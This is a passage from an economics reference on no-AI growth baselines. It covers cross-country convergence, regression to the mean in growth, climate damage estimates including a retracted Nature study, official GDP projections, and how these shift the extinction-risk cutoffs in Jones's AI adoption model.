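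Population shifts, by contrast, lower average growth. If the poor group's population grows 1 percent a year and the rich group's is constant, price-adjusted world growth per person falls from 2.9 to about 2.6 percent. Nobody's income grows more slowly, but a growing share of people live where incomes are low. This effect will continue for decades, since most countries with fast-growing populations are poor.

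The shift probably helps explain why the world trend of 2.07 percent since 1950, which O'Neill and colleagues use, is barely above the American one. The other likely reason is that poorer countries in general were not catching up for much of that period.

### When did poorer countries start to catch up?

In 1950, income per person in the United States was 17 times as high as in India. The ratio rose to nearly 30 by 1990, then fell to 9 by 2017. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021) give this example in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, which tests whether countries that start out poorer grow faster on average, without adjusting for differences in schooling, policy or anything else. For periods starting between 1960 and the mid-1990s, they found no such tendency, and in some datasets poorer countries grew more slowly. For periods starting later, poorer countries grew faster in all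 three datasets.

The average effect is small. Between 2000 and 2019, the typical developing country closed 0.4 percent of its income gap with the frontier each year, a pace that would halve the gap in about 170 years. For a country at one fifth of frontier income, that adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth instead of 1.6. India closed roughly 1.6 percent of its gap each year after 1990, but these estimates give its 1.4 billion people no more weight than a country of 2 million. The average country's record therefore understates how much the average person in a developing country gained.

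*Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) found a similar shift by looking at one decade at a time. Incomes diverged by 0.5 percent a year between 1985 and 1995, then converged by 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015.

Income gaps between countries can narrow because poorer countries speed up or because rich ones slow down, but only the first raises world growth. Patel and colleagues estimate that after the mid-1990s, average growth fell by about half a percentage point in rich countries, while it rose by a little under 1 point in low-income countries and about 1.5 points in middle-income ones. Most of the convergence therefore came from faster growth in poorer countries. Kremer and colleagues also find that both changes contributed. Imam (2026) adds in *Convergence from Above* that countries with incomes above their predicted long-run path tend to grow more slowly afterwards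 and slip down the world ranking. A baseline that already assumes slower frontier growth shouldn't count the convergence caused by that slowdown as a gain for poor countries.

Patel and colleagues think much of the improvement came from avoiding economic disasters. In the 1980s, 42 percent of low-income countries had negative average growth, compared with 16 percent in the 2010s. Kremer and colleagues point to policy and institutions. Of the 20 measures of these they could compare over time, including schooling and the quality of government, 17 became more alike across countries. But they can't say whether better policies caused the growth or resulted from it, and many of the policies that predicted growth in the 1990s no longer do.

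Other economists doubt that a new era began. Johnson and Papageorgiou's 2020 review concluded that poor countries were not catching up. Kremer and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the review's fixed 1960 starting point, which meant that decades of divergence offset the later gains. *(In)stability in the Dynamics of the Cross-Country Distribution of Income Per Capita* (2025) finds that the change since the 1990s came from high- and middle-income countries. The poorest countries seem to have followed the same pattern throughout 1970–2019, without catching up to the average. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) also challenges the conclusions of Kremer and colleagues. It notes an older objection that poorer countries can grow faster on average without the spread of incomes narrowing, because new shocks keep pushing countries apart. Patel and colleagues themselves found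 no meaningful narrowing, and have since reconsidered their conclusions about convergence in *We Were Wrong About Convergence* (2026).

These disputes are mostly about the poorest countries, especially in Africa. Patel and colleagues find much faster convergence when they leave out sub-Saharan Africa. That region's population is growing fastest, so a baseline can't treat it as an exception that will matter less with time.

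### Has catch-up stalled?

Catch-up growth has stalled for now outside China and India. The World Bank expects that by 2028, the other developing economies as a group will have gone nearly a decade without narrowing their income gap with advanced economies. Nearly half of all developing economies have failed to narrow the gap since 2019, according to Fortune (2026). In January, the World Bank (2026) reported that one in four developing economies was still poorer than in 2019.

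Some of this is due to the pandemic and the 2026 energy shock. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports that the IMF expects developing economies to grow 3.7 percent in 2026, down from 4.5 percent in 2025, before recovering to 4.4 percent in 2027. Advanced economies are expected to grow 2.1 percent in 2026. These rates are for total GDP, and the gap in growth per person is smaller because developing countries' populations are growing faster.

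The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in April, gives per-person forecasts for 2031:

| Region | Average, 2008–17 | Forecast for 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| All emerging and developing economies | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Emerging and developing Asia | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.5% | 2.2% |

The IMF expects total GDP in advanced economies to grow 1.5 percent that year, so all of these regions would be catching up again, though Africa and Latin America only slowly. But Kenny and Gehan (2023) note in *Scenarios for Future Global Growth to 2050* that the IMF's five-year forecasts tend to be too high. Their own central forecast also has convergence continuing until 2050, with slower growth in rich countries and in China.

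### Fast growth rarely lasts

A country's growth in one decade says little about its growth in the next. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared growth rates across decades for up to 142 countries. A country that grew 1 point faster than average in one decade grew only 0.2 to 0.4 points faster in the next. In their simplest equation,

growth in 2000–2010 = 2.3 percent + 0.205 × growth in 1990–2000

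If the same relationship held in later decades, a country growing 9 percent a year would slow to 4.1 percent in the next decade and 3.1 percent in the decade after. This slowdown is separate from the one caused by the shrinking gap in the first table, and it happens much faster.

When Pritchett and Summers wrote, the OECD expected income per person to grow 6.6 percent a year in China and 6.7 percent in India from 2011 to 2030. They thought China was more likely than most countries to slow down because its businesses depend heavily on the decisions of an authoritarian government. They also found that fast growth usually ends in a sudden drop rather than a gradual decline.

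China's growth has slowed gradually. Its economy grew 4.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). AFP's *China's third-quarter growth narrowly beats forecasts* reports that the government's target of 4.5 to 5 percent is the lowest in decades. The World Bank expects 4.2 percent in 2028 and attributes the slowdown to declining potential growth. Growth per person is slightly higher because China's population is shrinking, but it is still well below the average the OECD forecast. Even so, the economy grew 5 percent in 2025, more than a decade after the warning. India has not slowed. Its GDP grew 7.7 percent in 2025, and the World Bank expects 7 percent in 2028.

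So the rule describes countries on average and can be badly wrong for the two that matter most to a world baseline, but over 30 or 50 years it is still a better guide than extrapolation. It also applies to countries that are doing badly. Pritchett and Summers recall that economists were pessimistic about Africa shortly before African countries came to make up most of the world's fastest-growing economies. Recent growth is therefore weak evidence about the next few decades, whether the forecast is that India will grow 7 percent a year until 2050 because of its recent record or that poorer countries will fail to catch up over the next half-century because of the stall since 2019.

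The uncertainty is even greater over longer periods. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) estimates that countries take between 78 and 502 years to close half their distance from the common world trend.

### Why growth is worth more where people are poor

GDP counts a dollar the same whoever earns it, so 1 percent growth in a country at one fifth of frontier income adds only a fifth as much per person as 1 percent at the frontier. Welfare calculations reverse this. With logarithmic utility, 1 percent growth is worth the same to everybody, so the right weights are numbers of people. When γ exceeds 1, the same 1 percent is worth more to the poor person:

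value of 1 percent more consumption ∝ consumption^(1 − γ)

With γ = 2, the same percentage rise in consumption is worth five times as much to somebody who consumes a fifth as much. In the two-group world above, this gives the poor group 97 percent of the weight, compared with 58 percent when growth is weighted by price-adjusted GDP. A model that follows only American incomes leaves out nearly all of the growth that matters for current welfare.

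Country averages can also exaggerate how widely the gains are shared. *Growing Pains?*, a comment on Kremer and colleagues, points out that inequality rose within countries while incomes converged between them. If the gains went mainly to richer people in poor countries, they added less welfare than the averages imply.

### Would poorer people accept more AI risk?

In Jones's model, people with low consumption are more willing to risk their lives because they gain so much from higher living standards. He applies this to poor Americans as well as to poor countries. In the SIEPR article, he adds that poorer nations might tolerate more risk if AI brings them large gains.

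The effect is strong in Jones's formulas, but they become unreliable at low incomes. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, where c is consumption relative to the US average. That is six years for the average American but only 0.4 for somebody at one fifth of that level. Jones cites an argument that the figure can hardly be below one, since anyone would give up a year's consumption to be alive to consume it. Below one seventh of average American consumption, the formula implies that life is worse than death. With γ = 1.5, a year of life at one fifth of average American consumption is worth 1.6 years of consumption, which is low but not absurd, so the following cutoffs use γ = 1.5.

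If incomes grow 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it, the extinction-risk cutoff is 10.3 percent at American consumption and 25.3 percent at one fifth of that level. With logarithmic utility, the two cutoffs are closer, at 36 and 43 percent.

The poor country's cutoff is higher for two reasons. Poor people gain more from growth, and in the model, their deaths also count as a smaller loss because a year at low consumption provides 3.5 units of well-being instead of 6. Many people would reject the second reason as a basis for policy. If a year of life at today's consumption counts as 6 units for everybody, the poor country's cutoff falls from 25.3 to 18.5 percent. That is still well above the American figure, so somewhat more than half of the difference comes from poor people's larger gains from growth.

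### The cost of caution with and without catch-up

The next table shows how far catch-up without AI would lower the cutoff. It applies Jones's formula, with γ = 1.5 and an effective discount rate of 2 percent, to the country at one fifth of frontier income. The last column adds up the welfare of all 8 billion people in the two-group world. In every row, AI brings 10 percent growth to everyone.

| Growth without AI | Cutoff, poor country | Cutoff, world |
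|---|---|---|
| Frontier 2%, poor country doesn't grow | 47.5% | 42.4% |
| Frontier stagnates, poor country closes 1% of the gap a year | 32.8% | 30.9% |
| Frontier 2%, gap never narrows | 25.3% | 23.3% |
| Frontier 2%, poor country closes 0.4% of the gap a year | 21.4% | 19.9% |
| Frontier 2%, poor country closes 1% of the gap a year | 17.7% | 16.7% |

The third row matches the combined record of developing countries outside China and India since 2019, and the fourth matches the average that Patel and colleagues found for 2000–2019. India has done better than the last row assumes. Moving from the third row to the last lowers the poor country's cutoff by almost 8 points, so the acceptable risk for that country in the model depends heavily on whether catch-up resumes. Even so, the world cutoff in every row is higher than the 10.3 percent for a world of average Americans.

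Catch-up also lets poor countries keep growing when new ideas are scarce. If the frontier stopped growing today, a country at one fifth of the frontier's income could still raise its income almost fivefold by adopting existing ideas. In the second row, the poor country's cutoff is 32.8 percent, compared with 47.5 percent if its own income stands still. A model that assumes stagnation everywhere because research is getting harder therefore overstates what poor countries would lose without AI.

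All of these figures depend on AI reaching poor countries quickly, and their slow adoption of other methods gives reason to doubt that it will. According to Fortune, the United States and China account for more than three quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment. If AI raised growth in the poor country to only 5 percent, its cutoff would fall from 25.3 to 16.5 percent if the gap would never narrow without AI, and from 17.7 to 8.0 percent if the country would close 1 percent of the gap a year without AI. If AI didn't raise growth there at all, the cutoff would be zero, because its people would share the risk of extinction and gain nothing.

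## Does climate change lower the growth rate or only the level of income?

Most of the evidence suggests that warming lowers the level of income, with losses that build up over a decade or more and then stop growing unless temperatures keep rising. If so, climate change lowers annual growth in a no-AI baseline by about 0.06 percentage points until 2100, leaving income about 4 percent lower than it would otherwise be. Other estimates range from almost nothing to 0.7 points a year, and the highest doesn't assume a lasting effect on growth.

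### Losing 5 percent once or 0.2 points every year

Suppose income would grow 2 percent a year without climate damage. A level effect might make income 5 percent lower than that from today onwards, while a growth effect might cut growth to 1.8 percent a year. The table shows income as a multiple of today's.

| Years from now | No damage | 5 percent lower | Growth 0.2 points lower | Loss from slower growth |
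|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 100 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 18% |
| 200 | 54.6 | 51.9 | 36.6 | 33% |

The growth effect is the smaller loss for the first 26 years, but after two centuries it is more than six times as large.

In Jones's adoption model with γ = 2 and an effective discount rate of 2 percent, though, the level effect and the growth effect each lower the welfare of the future without AI by 1.3 units out of 325. The losses are equal because the level effect starts at once, while the growth effect does most of its damage in years that the model discounts heavily. If the same damage also occurs in the future with AI, the extinction-risk cutoff rises from 4.9 percent to 5.1 percent for the level effect and 5.2 percent for the growth effect.

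The distinction matters more for estimating the damage. Economists have to infer losses in 2100 from what happened after past hot years, and their estimates depend heavily on how long they think each year's loss lasts.

### What economists can learn from hot years

Hot countries are poorer than cool ones on average, but they also differ in history, institutions and much else. Panel studies, which follow many countries over many years, therefore compare each country with itself. In simplified form, they estimate

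growth = effect of temperature + country effect + year effect + everything else

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, and the year effect removes shocks that hit all countries at once, such as a global recession. The remaining variation shows whether, say, India grows more slowly than usual in years when it is hotter than usual.

To turn this into a forecast, economists need to know how much of the lost output a country recovers after a hot year. Suppose an extra degree costs a country 1 percent of its output in the year it occurs. If output recovers fully the next year, a permanently hotter climate costs 1 percent of output every year, which is a level effect. If output never recovers, each hot year takes away another 1 percent, and after 50 years the country is about 40 percent poorer than it would have been. If 85 percent of the loss carries over from each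 year to the next, the total loss grows for a couple of decades and levels off at about 6.5 percent.

The last two cases are hard to tell apart in the data. Five years after a single hot year, output would still be 1 percent lower if the loss were permanent and 0.4 percent lower if 85 percent of it carried over each year. Growth rates routinely swing by several percentage points for other reasons, so a difference of 0.6 percent is easy to miss.

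Heat also tends to persist. *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?* (Nath, Ramey and Klenow, 2025) finds that in hot countries about 40 percent of an unexpected rise in temperature remains after one year and 20 percent after five. Output may stay low only because the weather is still hot, and an economist who ignores this will overestimate how long the damage from one hot year lasts.

A permanent change in climate may also have different effects from a run of unusual years, since people can adapt to it by changing crops or installing air conditioning. Studies that try to measure the effects of slow changes directly have reached conflicting results. *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* (2025) uses data on regions within countries. Using year-to-year changes, it estimates a loss of about 35 percent by 2100 for 2 degrees of warming, but when it compares changes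 over longer periods, the global loss is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *The Economic Impact of Low- and High-Frequency Temperature Changes* (2025) separates slow warming from yearly fluctuations in 50 countries and finds that slow warming substantially reduces growth.

*Observational uncertainty is the primary source of climate uncertainty in impacts projections* (2026) shows that small differences between historical weather datasets can lead to large differences in projected damage.

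### From permanent growth effects to fading ones

Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the adoption model) and Benjamin Olken pioneered this approach in 2012. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2026) describes their results. Dell, Jones and Olken found that a hotter year significantly reduces growth in countries with below-median income. The effect was smaller and imprecise for richer countries. They also found effects on growth for at least ten years after the hot year. However, they declined to project losses from future warming, because short-run fluctuations are weak evidence about adaptation, new technology or spillovers between countries.

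In 2015, Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel let the effect of temperature depend on how hot a country already is. They found that output peaks at an average temperature of about 13°C, so an extra degree helps Norway and hurts Nigeria. They projected a global loss of 20 to 30 percent of GDP by the end of the century, assuming that a permanently warmer climate would reduce growth every year, as a single hot year does. Their evidence for permanent growth effects was only suggestive, and they warned that such effects were hard to distinguish from level effects.

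Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton tested how much such results depend on the choice of equation. In 2021 they estimated 800 plausible equations and checked how well each predicted data they had not used to fit it. Equations in which temperature affects growth gave a very wide range of losses for 2100, while the range was much narrower for equations in which temperature affects only the level of GDP. The version the researchers preferred implies that several degrees of warming would reduce world GDP by 1 to 3 percent. The wide range is a good reason not to rely on any single growth-effect equation, but a narrow range of forecasts doesn't by itself show that warming affects only the level of GDP.

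Nath and colleagues add an argument from growth theory. A country's technology depends partly on what it developed itself and partly on what it adopts from the frontier. In their model,

technology this year ∝ efficiency × (own technology last year)^(1 − ω) × (frontier technology last year)^ω

Here efficiency is how well a country adopts and develops technology, and ω is the weight of foreign ideas. Suppose a hotter climate permanently lowers efficiency by 1 percent. If ω is zero, the country falls another 1 percent behind every year. If ω is 0.1, the gap levels off at about 10 percent, because the country keeps benefiting from progress elsewhere.

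Several patterns suggest that ω is above zero. Countries at the technological frontier grow at similar rates however many patents they produce, and income gaps between countries persist for a long time while differences in growth don't. Permanent growth effects would also imply, implausibly, that warming makes sub-Saharan Africa 88 percent poorer by 2099 than it would otherwise be and nearly doubles Europe's income.

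Nath and colleagues project that 3.7 degrees of warming would lower world GDP in 2099 by 8 to 13 percent. Africa would lose 21 percent, while Europe would gain 0.6 percent. If each year's heat affected only that year's output, Africa's loss would be 5 percent. They base these projections on 1960–2019 data on how temperature shocks affected GDP over the following decade. The projections for Africa are the least certain, because its hottest countries will reach temperatures that no country in the data has experienced.

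Borrowing ideas can't make up for slower innovation at the frontier, so the model implies permanently slower growth worldwide if heat made research less productive everywhere. Nath and colleagues include such an effect, which accounts for almost one percentage point of the loss in 2099, but they have no direct evidence that warming slows innovation.

In semi-endogenous growth theory, even a permanent fall in research productivity would lower only the level of income, not its long-run growth rate. With β = 3, a permanent 10 percent fall in research productivity at any given level of technology would eventually leave income about 3.5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

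### Eight estimates for the United States

Published estimates also differ because they assume different amounts of warming and measure it from different starting points. Kopits and colleagues, mostly at the US Environmental Protection Agency, therefore recalculated eight of them using the same projections of population, growth and emissions. Averaged across their simulations, the United States is 2.7 degrees warmer in 2100 than in 1980–2010.

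| Study | How long the effect of a hot year on GDP lasts | Loss of US GDP in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) | Forever | 16.5% |
| Nath and colleagues | Many years | 3.4% |
| Kalkuhl and Wenz (2020) | Briefly | 3.4% |
| Harding and colleagues (2025) | Many years | 1.8% |
| Casey and colleagues (2023) | Several years | 0.6% |
| Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021) | Briefly | 0.5% |
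| Acevedo and colleagues (2020) | Briefly | 0.5% |
| Kahn and colleagues (2021) | Several years, with adaptation | 0.4% |

The 85 percent carry-over in the earlier example comes from the estimate by Harding and colleagues. Replacing a permanent effect with one that fades by only 15 percent a year cuts the loss in 2100 from 16.5 to 1.8 percent, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

The estimated loss doesn't depend only on how long damage lasts. Kalkuhl and Wenz assume mostly short-lived effects but get the same loss as Nath and colleagues, because in their estimates output peaks at an average temperature of 5.4°C rather than about 13°C. Kahn and colleagues find persistent effects but assume people adapt to a new climate within 30 years.

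The losses range from 0.4 to 3.4 percent if Burke and colleagues are excluded. With their own methods and inputs, the same studies gave losses of 1.6 to 13.8 percent in a scenario with very high emissions, so the first range is lower partly because it assumes less warming.

These GDP losses leave out some of the harm to people. They exclude large rises in sea level, because those have not happened yet, and deaths, because GDP doesn't count them. When Kopits and colleagues add deaths from heat and wildfire smoke, the damage to Americans from an extra ton of carbon dioxide rises from $10–$65 to $46–$99. At the low end, these deaths add more to the damage than all the lost output does. In a model like Jones's, they belong in the health baseline, because subtracting their dollar value from income would not account for shorter lives.

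### Local heat and global heat

The year effect in panel studies removes from the estimate any damage that hits all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, argue that most of the damage is of this kind. They compare world GDP per person with global average temperature, oceans included, and conclude that one degree of permanent warming lowers world GDP per person by more than 20 percent.

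Their data cover 43 countries since 1860 and 173 countries since 1960. To avoid comparing two series that both rise over time, they use unexpected departures from the temperature trend, which come from natural causes such as El Niño and volcanic eruptions. In the larger set of countries, a one-degree shock lowers world GDP per person by 14 percent at the low point, six years later. Because about half of the shock persists for several years, they also estimate the effect of a full, lasting degree of warming, which lowers GDP per person by 22 percent. The data since 1860 give 34 percent.

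When they apply the same method to each country's own temperature, a lasting 1°C rise lowers GDP by only 3 percent, in line with earlier work. They attribute the gap to extreme weather. Droughts, storms and heavy rain depend more on ocean temperatures and humidity around the world than on a country's own temperature that year. These extremes account for about half of the estimated effect.

Bilal and Känzig project that a further 2 degrees of warming by 2100 would make GDP per person 53 percent lower than it would be without that warming, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 29 to 77 percent. If income would otherwise grow 2 percent a year from 2024, it would still grow about 1 percent a year, reaching about 2.1 times its 2024 level in 2100 instead of 4.6 times. They assume that warming has lasting effects on the level of income but no permanent effect on its growth rate, so the argument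 about shared technology is not a reason to dismiss their result.

The main weakness of this method is that it has only one global temperature for each year, whereas a panel study has thousands of combinations of country and year. Other worldwide events can therefore distort the result more easily. Kopits and colleagues left the method out of their comparison partly for this reason. Bilal and Känzig reply that the estimate hardly changes when they control for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, or when they exclude El Niño and volcanic eruptions. They also get similar results for 1860–1928 and for 1980–2019.

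The result is harder to reconcile with the growth record, because it implies that by 2019 warming was already reducing world growth by a third, or about 0.7 percentage points if growth would otherwise have been 2 percent. Bilal and Känzig say nobody noticed because the damage builds up slowly and ordinary fluctuations hide it. But Vollrath's accounting explains most of the recent US slowdown without any climate damage, and the limited part that remains is hard to square with an effect that large. The effect may be weaker in rich countries, though Bilal and Känzig's evidence on this is noisy. Their estimate is a reason to test a much lower baseline, but one study with such wide uncertainty is not enough to make that the central case.

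### The retraction of the 19 percent estimate

The best-known recent estimate of climate change's effect on income no longer stands in its published form. *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024), published in *Nature*, used data from more than 1,600 regions and included daily temperature swings and extreme rainfall as well as average temperatures. It projected that income would be 19 percent lower within 26 years than without climate impacts, whatever happened to emissions, with a likely range of 11 to 29 percent. By 2100 the projected loss was 62 percent, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

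*Nature* published two critiques in August 2025. In one, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, a co-author of the 2015 study, showed that the criticised study's results depended heavily on faulty data from Uzbekistan. In *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), where the criticised study's three authors work, explains the error. The figures for 1995–1999 used market exchange rates instead of adjusting for local prices. The data from 2000 onwards came from a different source, so Uzbekistan's output seemed to jump between 1999 and 2000. The critics calculated that excluding Uzbekistan brought the projected losses close to those in earlier studies, which were about a third of the original projection.

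In the other critique, Christof Schötz argued that the study greatly understated the uncertainty of its results. Regions of the same country tend to boom and slump together, so 1,600 regions provide much less information than 1,600 independent observations. He found that the results were not statistically significant once he corrected for this.

A revised version of the analysis came out the same month. It used corrected data, added controls for trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for links between regions up to 500 kilometers apart. The projected loss by mid-century fell only from 19 to 17 percent, but the likely range widened to 6 to 31 percent. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision didn't resolve his objection, because regions in the same economic zone can move together even when they are far apart.

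The authors retracted the paper on December 3, 2025. According to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), *Nature* had decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors planned to submit a new version for peer review.

In November 2024, the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, built the study's damage estimates into its long-term climate scenarios. NGFS (2024) reported that this significantly increased projected losses. After the critiques appeared, the network posted a warning on its website. On the day the study was retracted, NGFS (2025) told users to take the retraction into account when applying the scenarios, and promised a new method for the next edition, due at the end of 2026. Results that didn't use the damage estimates, such as the costs of cutting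 emissions, were mostly unaffected.

A loss of 17 percent over 26 years would lower growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year, and the revised range corresponds to a reduction of 0.2 to 1.4 points. Because the correction left one of the two main objections in dispute, a no-AI baseline shouldn't rest on this estimate.

### How much to deduct from the baseline

The UN Environment Programme expects warming of 2.8 degrees above preindustrial levels by 2100 under current policies, or 2.6 degrees if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). The world was already about 1.1 degrees warmer in 2020 and has warmed further since, so roughly 1.5 degrees are still to come.

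The next table shows each global estimate scaled to that amount of warming, with the loss spread over the 74 years to 2100. The scaling is this reference's own and is approximate. For Burke and colleagues, it treats their estimate of 20 to 30 percent as the loss at 3.7 degrees. The cutoffs are for Jones's adoption model with γ = 2 and a 2 percent discount rate. They assume 2 percent growth before damage, the same climate damage with and without AI, and no further warming after 2100.

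| Estimate | Income loss in 2100 | Average loss of growth per year | Extinction-risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0% | 0 | 4.9% |
| Newell, Prest and Sexton | About 1% | 0.01 points | 4.9% |
| Nath and colleagues | 3–5% | 0.05–0.07 points | 5.0% |
| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel | 9–13% | 0.1–0.2 points | 5.0–5.1% |
| Bilal and Känzig | About 40% | 0.7 points | 6.1% |

The third row is the best central estimate because it fits both the data on temperature shocks and the evidence that countries share technology. It lowers a 2 percent baseline to about 1.94 percent until 2100, after which growth returns to 2 percent if temperatures stop rising. Uncertainty about emissions changes this estimate little. Skeptical Science's *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming* (2025) reports estimates of 2.4 to 2.9 degrees of warming under current policies, and half a degree more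 or less changes the deduction by about 0.02 percentage points.

If climate change permanently lowered the growth rate, income losses would keep growing even after temperatures stabilized. If income were 12 percent lower in 2100 than without climate change, annual growth would by then be about 0.35 percentage points lower, and a century later income would be 38 percent lower. The cutoff still rises by at most 0.2 percentage points at a discount rate of 2 percent, and from 3.5 to 3.8 percent at a discount rate of 1 percent.

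A world average understates the welfare loss because the damage is greatest in hot, poor countries. Scaling the African estimate by Nath and colleagues in the same way gives an income loss of about 9 percent by 2100, which lowers annual growth by 0.13 percentage points. This raises the cutoff from 25.3 to 26.1 percent (with γ = 1.5) for the earlier example of a country that starts at one fifth of frontier income and never catches up. Whether the country catches up matters about ten times as much as this climate loss.

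### Avoiding a double deduction

The damage studies measure losses against a hypothetical future without further warming. An analyst should therefore subtract the full loss only from a growth path that excludes climate damage. A historical trend already includes some damage, because the world warmed by almost one degree between 1960 and 2019, which lowered growth in that period.

With level effects, growth slows in proportion to the speed of warming. The world warmed about 0.017 degrees a year between 1960 and 2019, and current policies imply about 0.020 degrees a year until 2100. If each degree lowers income by just under 3 percent, as Nath and colleagues estimate, past warming lowered growth by about 0.05 points a year and future warming will lower it by about 0.06. The growth trend since 1960 already reflects the first effect, so a forecast that extends it should subtract only the extra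 0.01 points. A forecast that extends the 150-year American trend, which includes many decades of slower warming, should subtract about 0.04.

The same correction matters much more if Bilal and Känzig are right. They estimate that income per person would be more than 20 percent higher today without the warming since 1960, so warming has already lowered growth by about 0.3 points a year on average. A forecast that extends the trend since 1960 should then subtract about 0.4 points instead of 0.7. A forecast that extends the slower growth of the late 2010s should subtract almost nothing, because by then warming was already reducing growth by as much each year as it will in the future.

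If warming permanently lowers the growth rate, a trend extrapolated from past growth includes less of the future damage than it would if warming lowered only the level of income. Growth then depends on how hot the world is, and every future decade will be hotter than the past average.

Forecasts are harder to adjust for climate damage than trends are. Kopits and colleagues subtract damage from growth projections that combine statistical methods with experts' judgments. The statistical methods use data from a period when the climate was already warming, and the experts may have allowed for climate change in their forecasts, so this approach may count some damage twice. The same risk applies to official forecasts, the OECD's climate scenarios and the long-run socioeconomic projections that climate economists use. An analyst needs to check how each treats climate damage before deducting anything.

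## What growth do governments and the OECD project?

Most official projections put growth in rich countries below the historical 2 percent per person. The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) projections for the United States imply growth of about 1.4 percent a year over the next 30 years, and the OECD assumes that the technological frontier advances 1 percent a year. The White House is the exception and projects 3 percent growth in total GDP. None of these projections includes transformative AI, but CBO's now include a small gain from ordinary AI.

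### Labor, capital and TFP

To project potential GDP, official forecasters usually run the first section's TFP calculation in reverse. They forecast TFP, capital and labor, then add up the contributions:

growth of potential GDP = TFP growth + capital share × capital growth + labor share × labor growth

Over several decades, capital tends to grow about as fast as output, because businesses invest more when there is more to sell. The formula then simplifies to

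long-run GDP growth = labor force growth + TFP growth / labor share

If the labor force grows 0.5 percent a year, TFP grows 0.8 percent and labor's share is two thirds, GDP grows 0.5 + 0.8/(2/3) = 1.7 percent. A long-run projection therefore depends mainly on how many people will work and how fast TFP will grow. The number of workers is fairly predictable for 20 years, apart from immigration, since most of them have already been born. TFP growth is much harder to predict, and forecasters mostly assume it will resemble its past average.

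CBO projects TFP growth by taking a weighted average of growth over the past 25 years, then adjusting it for policies and events that differ a lot from those of that period (Betz 2025, *CBO's Economic Forecast*). After the recent surge in immigration, for instance, it lowered projected TFP growth for the first five years because the new workers were younger and less educated than average. It also added a slowly growing boost from the scientists and engineers among them.

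### Why an average misses a break in the trend

Suppose productivity has grown 2 percent a year for decades and then slows permanently to 1 percent. Ten years later, a simple 25-year average of growth is still 1.6 percent, and it takes another 15 years to reach 1 percent. A 2 percent projection made when growth slowed would overestimate the level of productivity 30 years later by 35 percent. Giving recent years more weight would speed up the adjustment, but it would also make the forecast more sensitive to temporary booms and slumps.

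The average responds just as slowly when growth accelerates. If growth jumped from 2 to 10 percent, the 25-year average would be only 2.3 percent after the first year.

A past average also includes growth from the temporary sources described earlier, such as longer schooling. CBO adjusts for changes in the number of scientists and engineers, but extending the average still assumes that these sources will continue or something will replace them.

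Forecasters may also leave out a break in the growth trend that they consider possible. In its January forecast, CBO (2026) says it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. A 10 percent chance of explosive growth from AI would barely move the middle of that range. Such forecasts are therefore useful as a baseline without transformative AI, but they are not evidence that transformative AI is unlikely.

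### The latest projections

CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that potential GDP will grow more slowly after 2030 because output per worker will grow more slowly. *National Debt Projected to Hit 175% of GDP* (2026) reports CBO's longer-term projection, in which GDP growth falls from 2.4 percent in 2026 to 1.5 percent by the mid-2050s. The 3 percent assumption comes from the White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), and the world figures come from Guillemette's *OECD global long-run economic scenarios* (2025).

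| Projection | Growth per year | Measure | Horizon | AI | Climate damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, ten-year | 2.1%, then 1.8% from 2031 | Total US potential GDP | 2036 | Small allowance | Not specified |
| CBO, long-term | 1.7% on average, 1.5% at the end | Total US GDP | 2056 | Included; size after 2036 not published | Not specified |
| White House | 3.0% | Total US GDP | 11-year budget window | Not specified | Not specified |
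| OECD, world total | 2.9%, falling to about 1.3% after 2050 | Total world potential GDP | 2100 | No separate term | Included |
| OECD, world per person | About 2%, falling to 1.25% by 2050 | World potential GDP per person | 2100 | No separate term | Included |
| OECD, member countries | 1.5% on average | Potential GDP per person | 2050 | No separate term | Included |

With Penn Wharton's population figures from the first section, CBO's 30-year average comes to about 1.4 percent growth per person, and the White House's 3 percent comes to about 2.6 percent. If the White House is right, the US economy will be about 13 percent larger in 2036 than CBO expects.

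Other official bodies also assume productivity growth below 2 percent. In their 2025 report, the trustees of the US Social Security system assumed that output per hour would grow 1.63 percent a year in the long run. The European Commission's 2024 Ageing Report, which runs to 2070, assumes that TFP growth in EU countries will settle at 0.8 percent a year, which implies growth of roughly 1.2 percent in output per hour once investment keeps pace. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility cut its medium-term estimate of productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 percent in November 2025, after repeatedly forecasting a recovery that did not come. Income per person can grow more slowly than these rates as populations age and a smaller share of people work.

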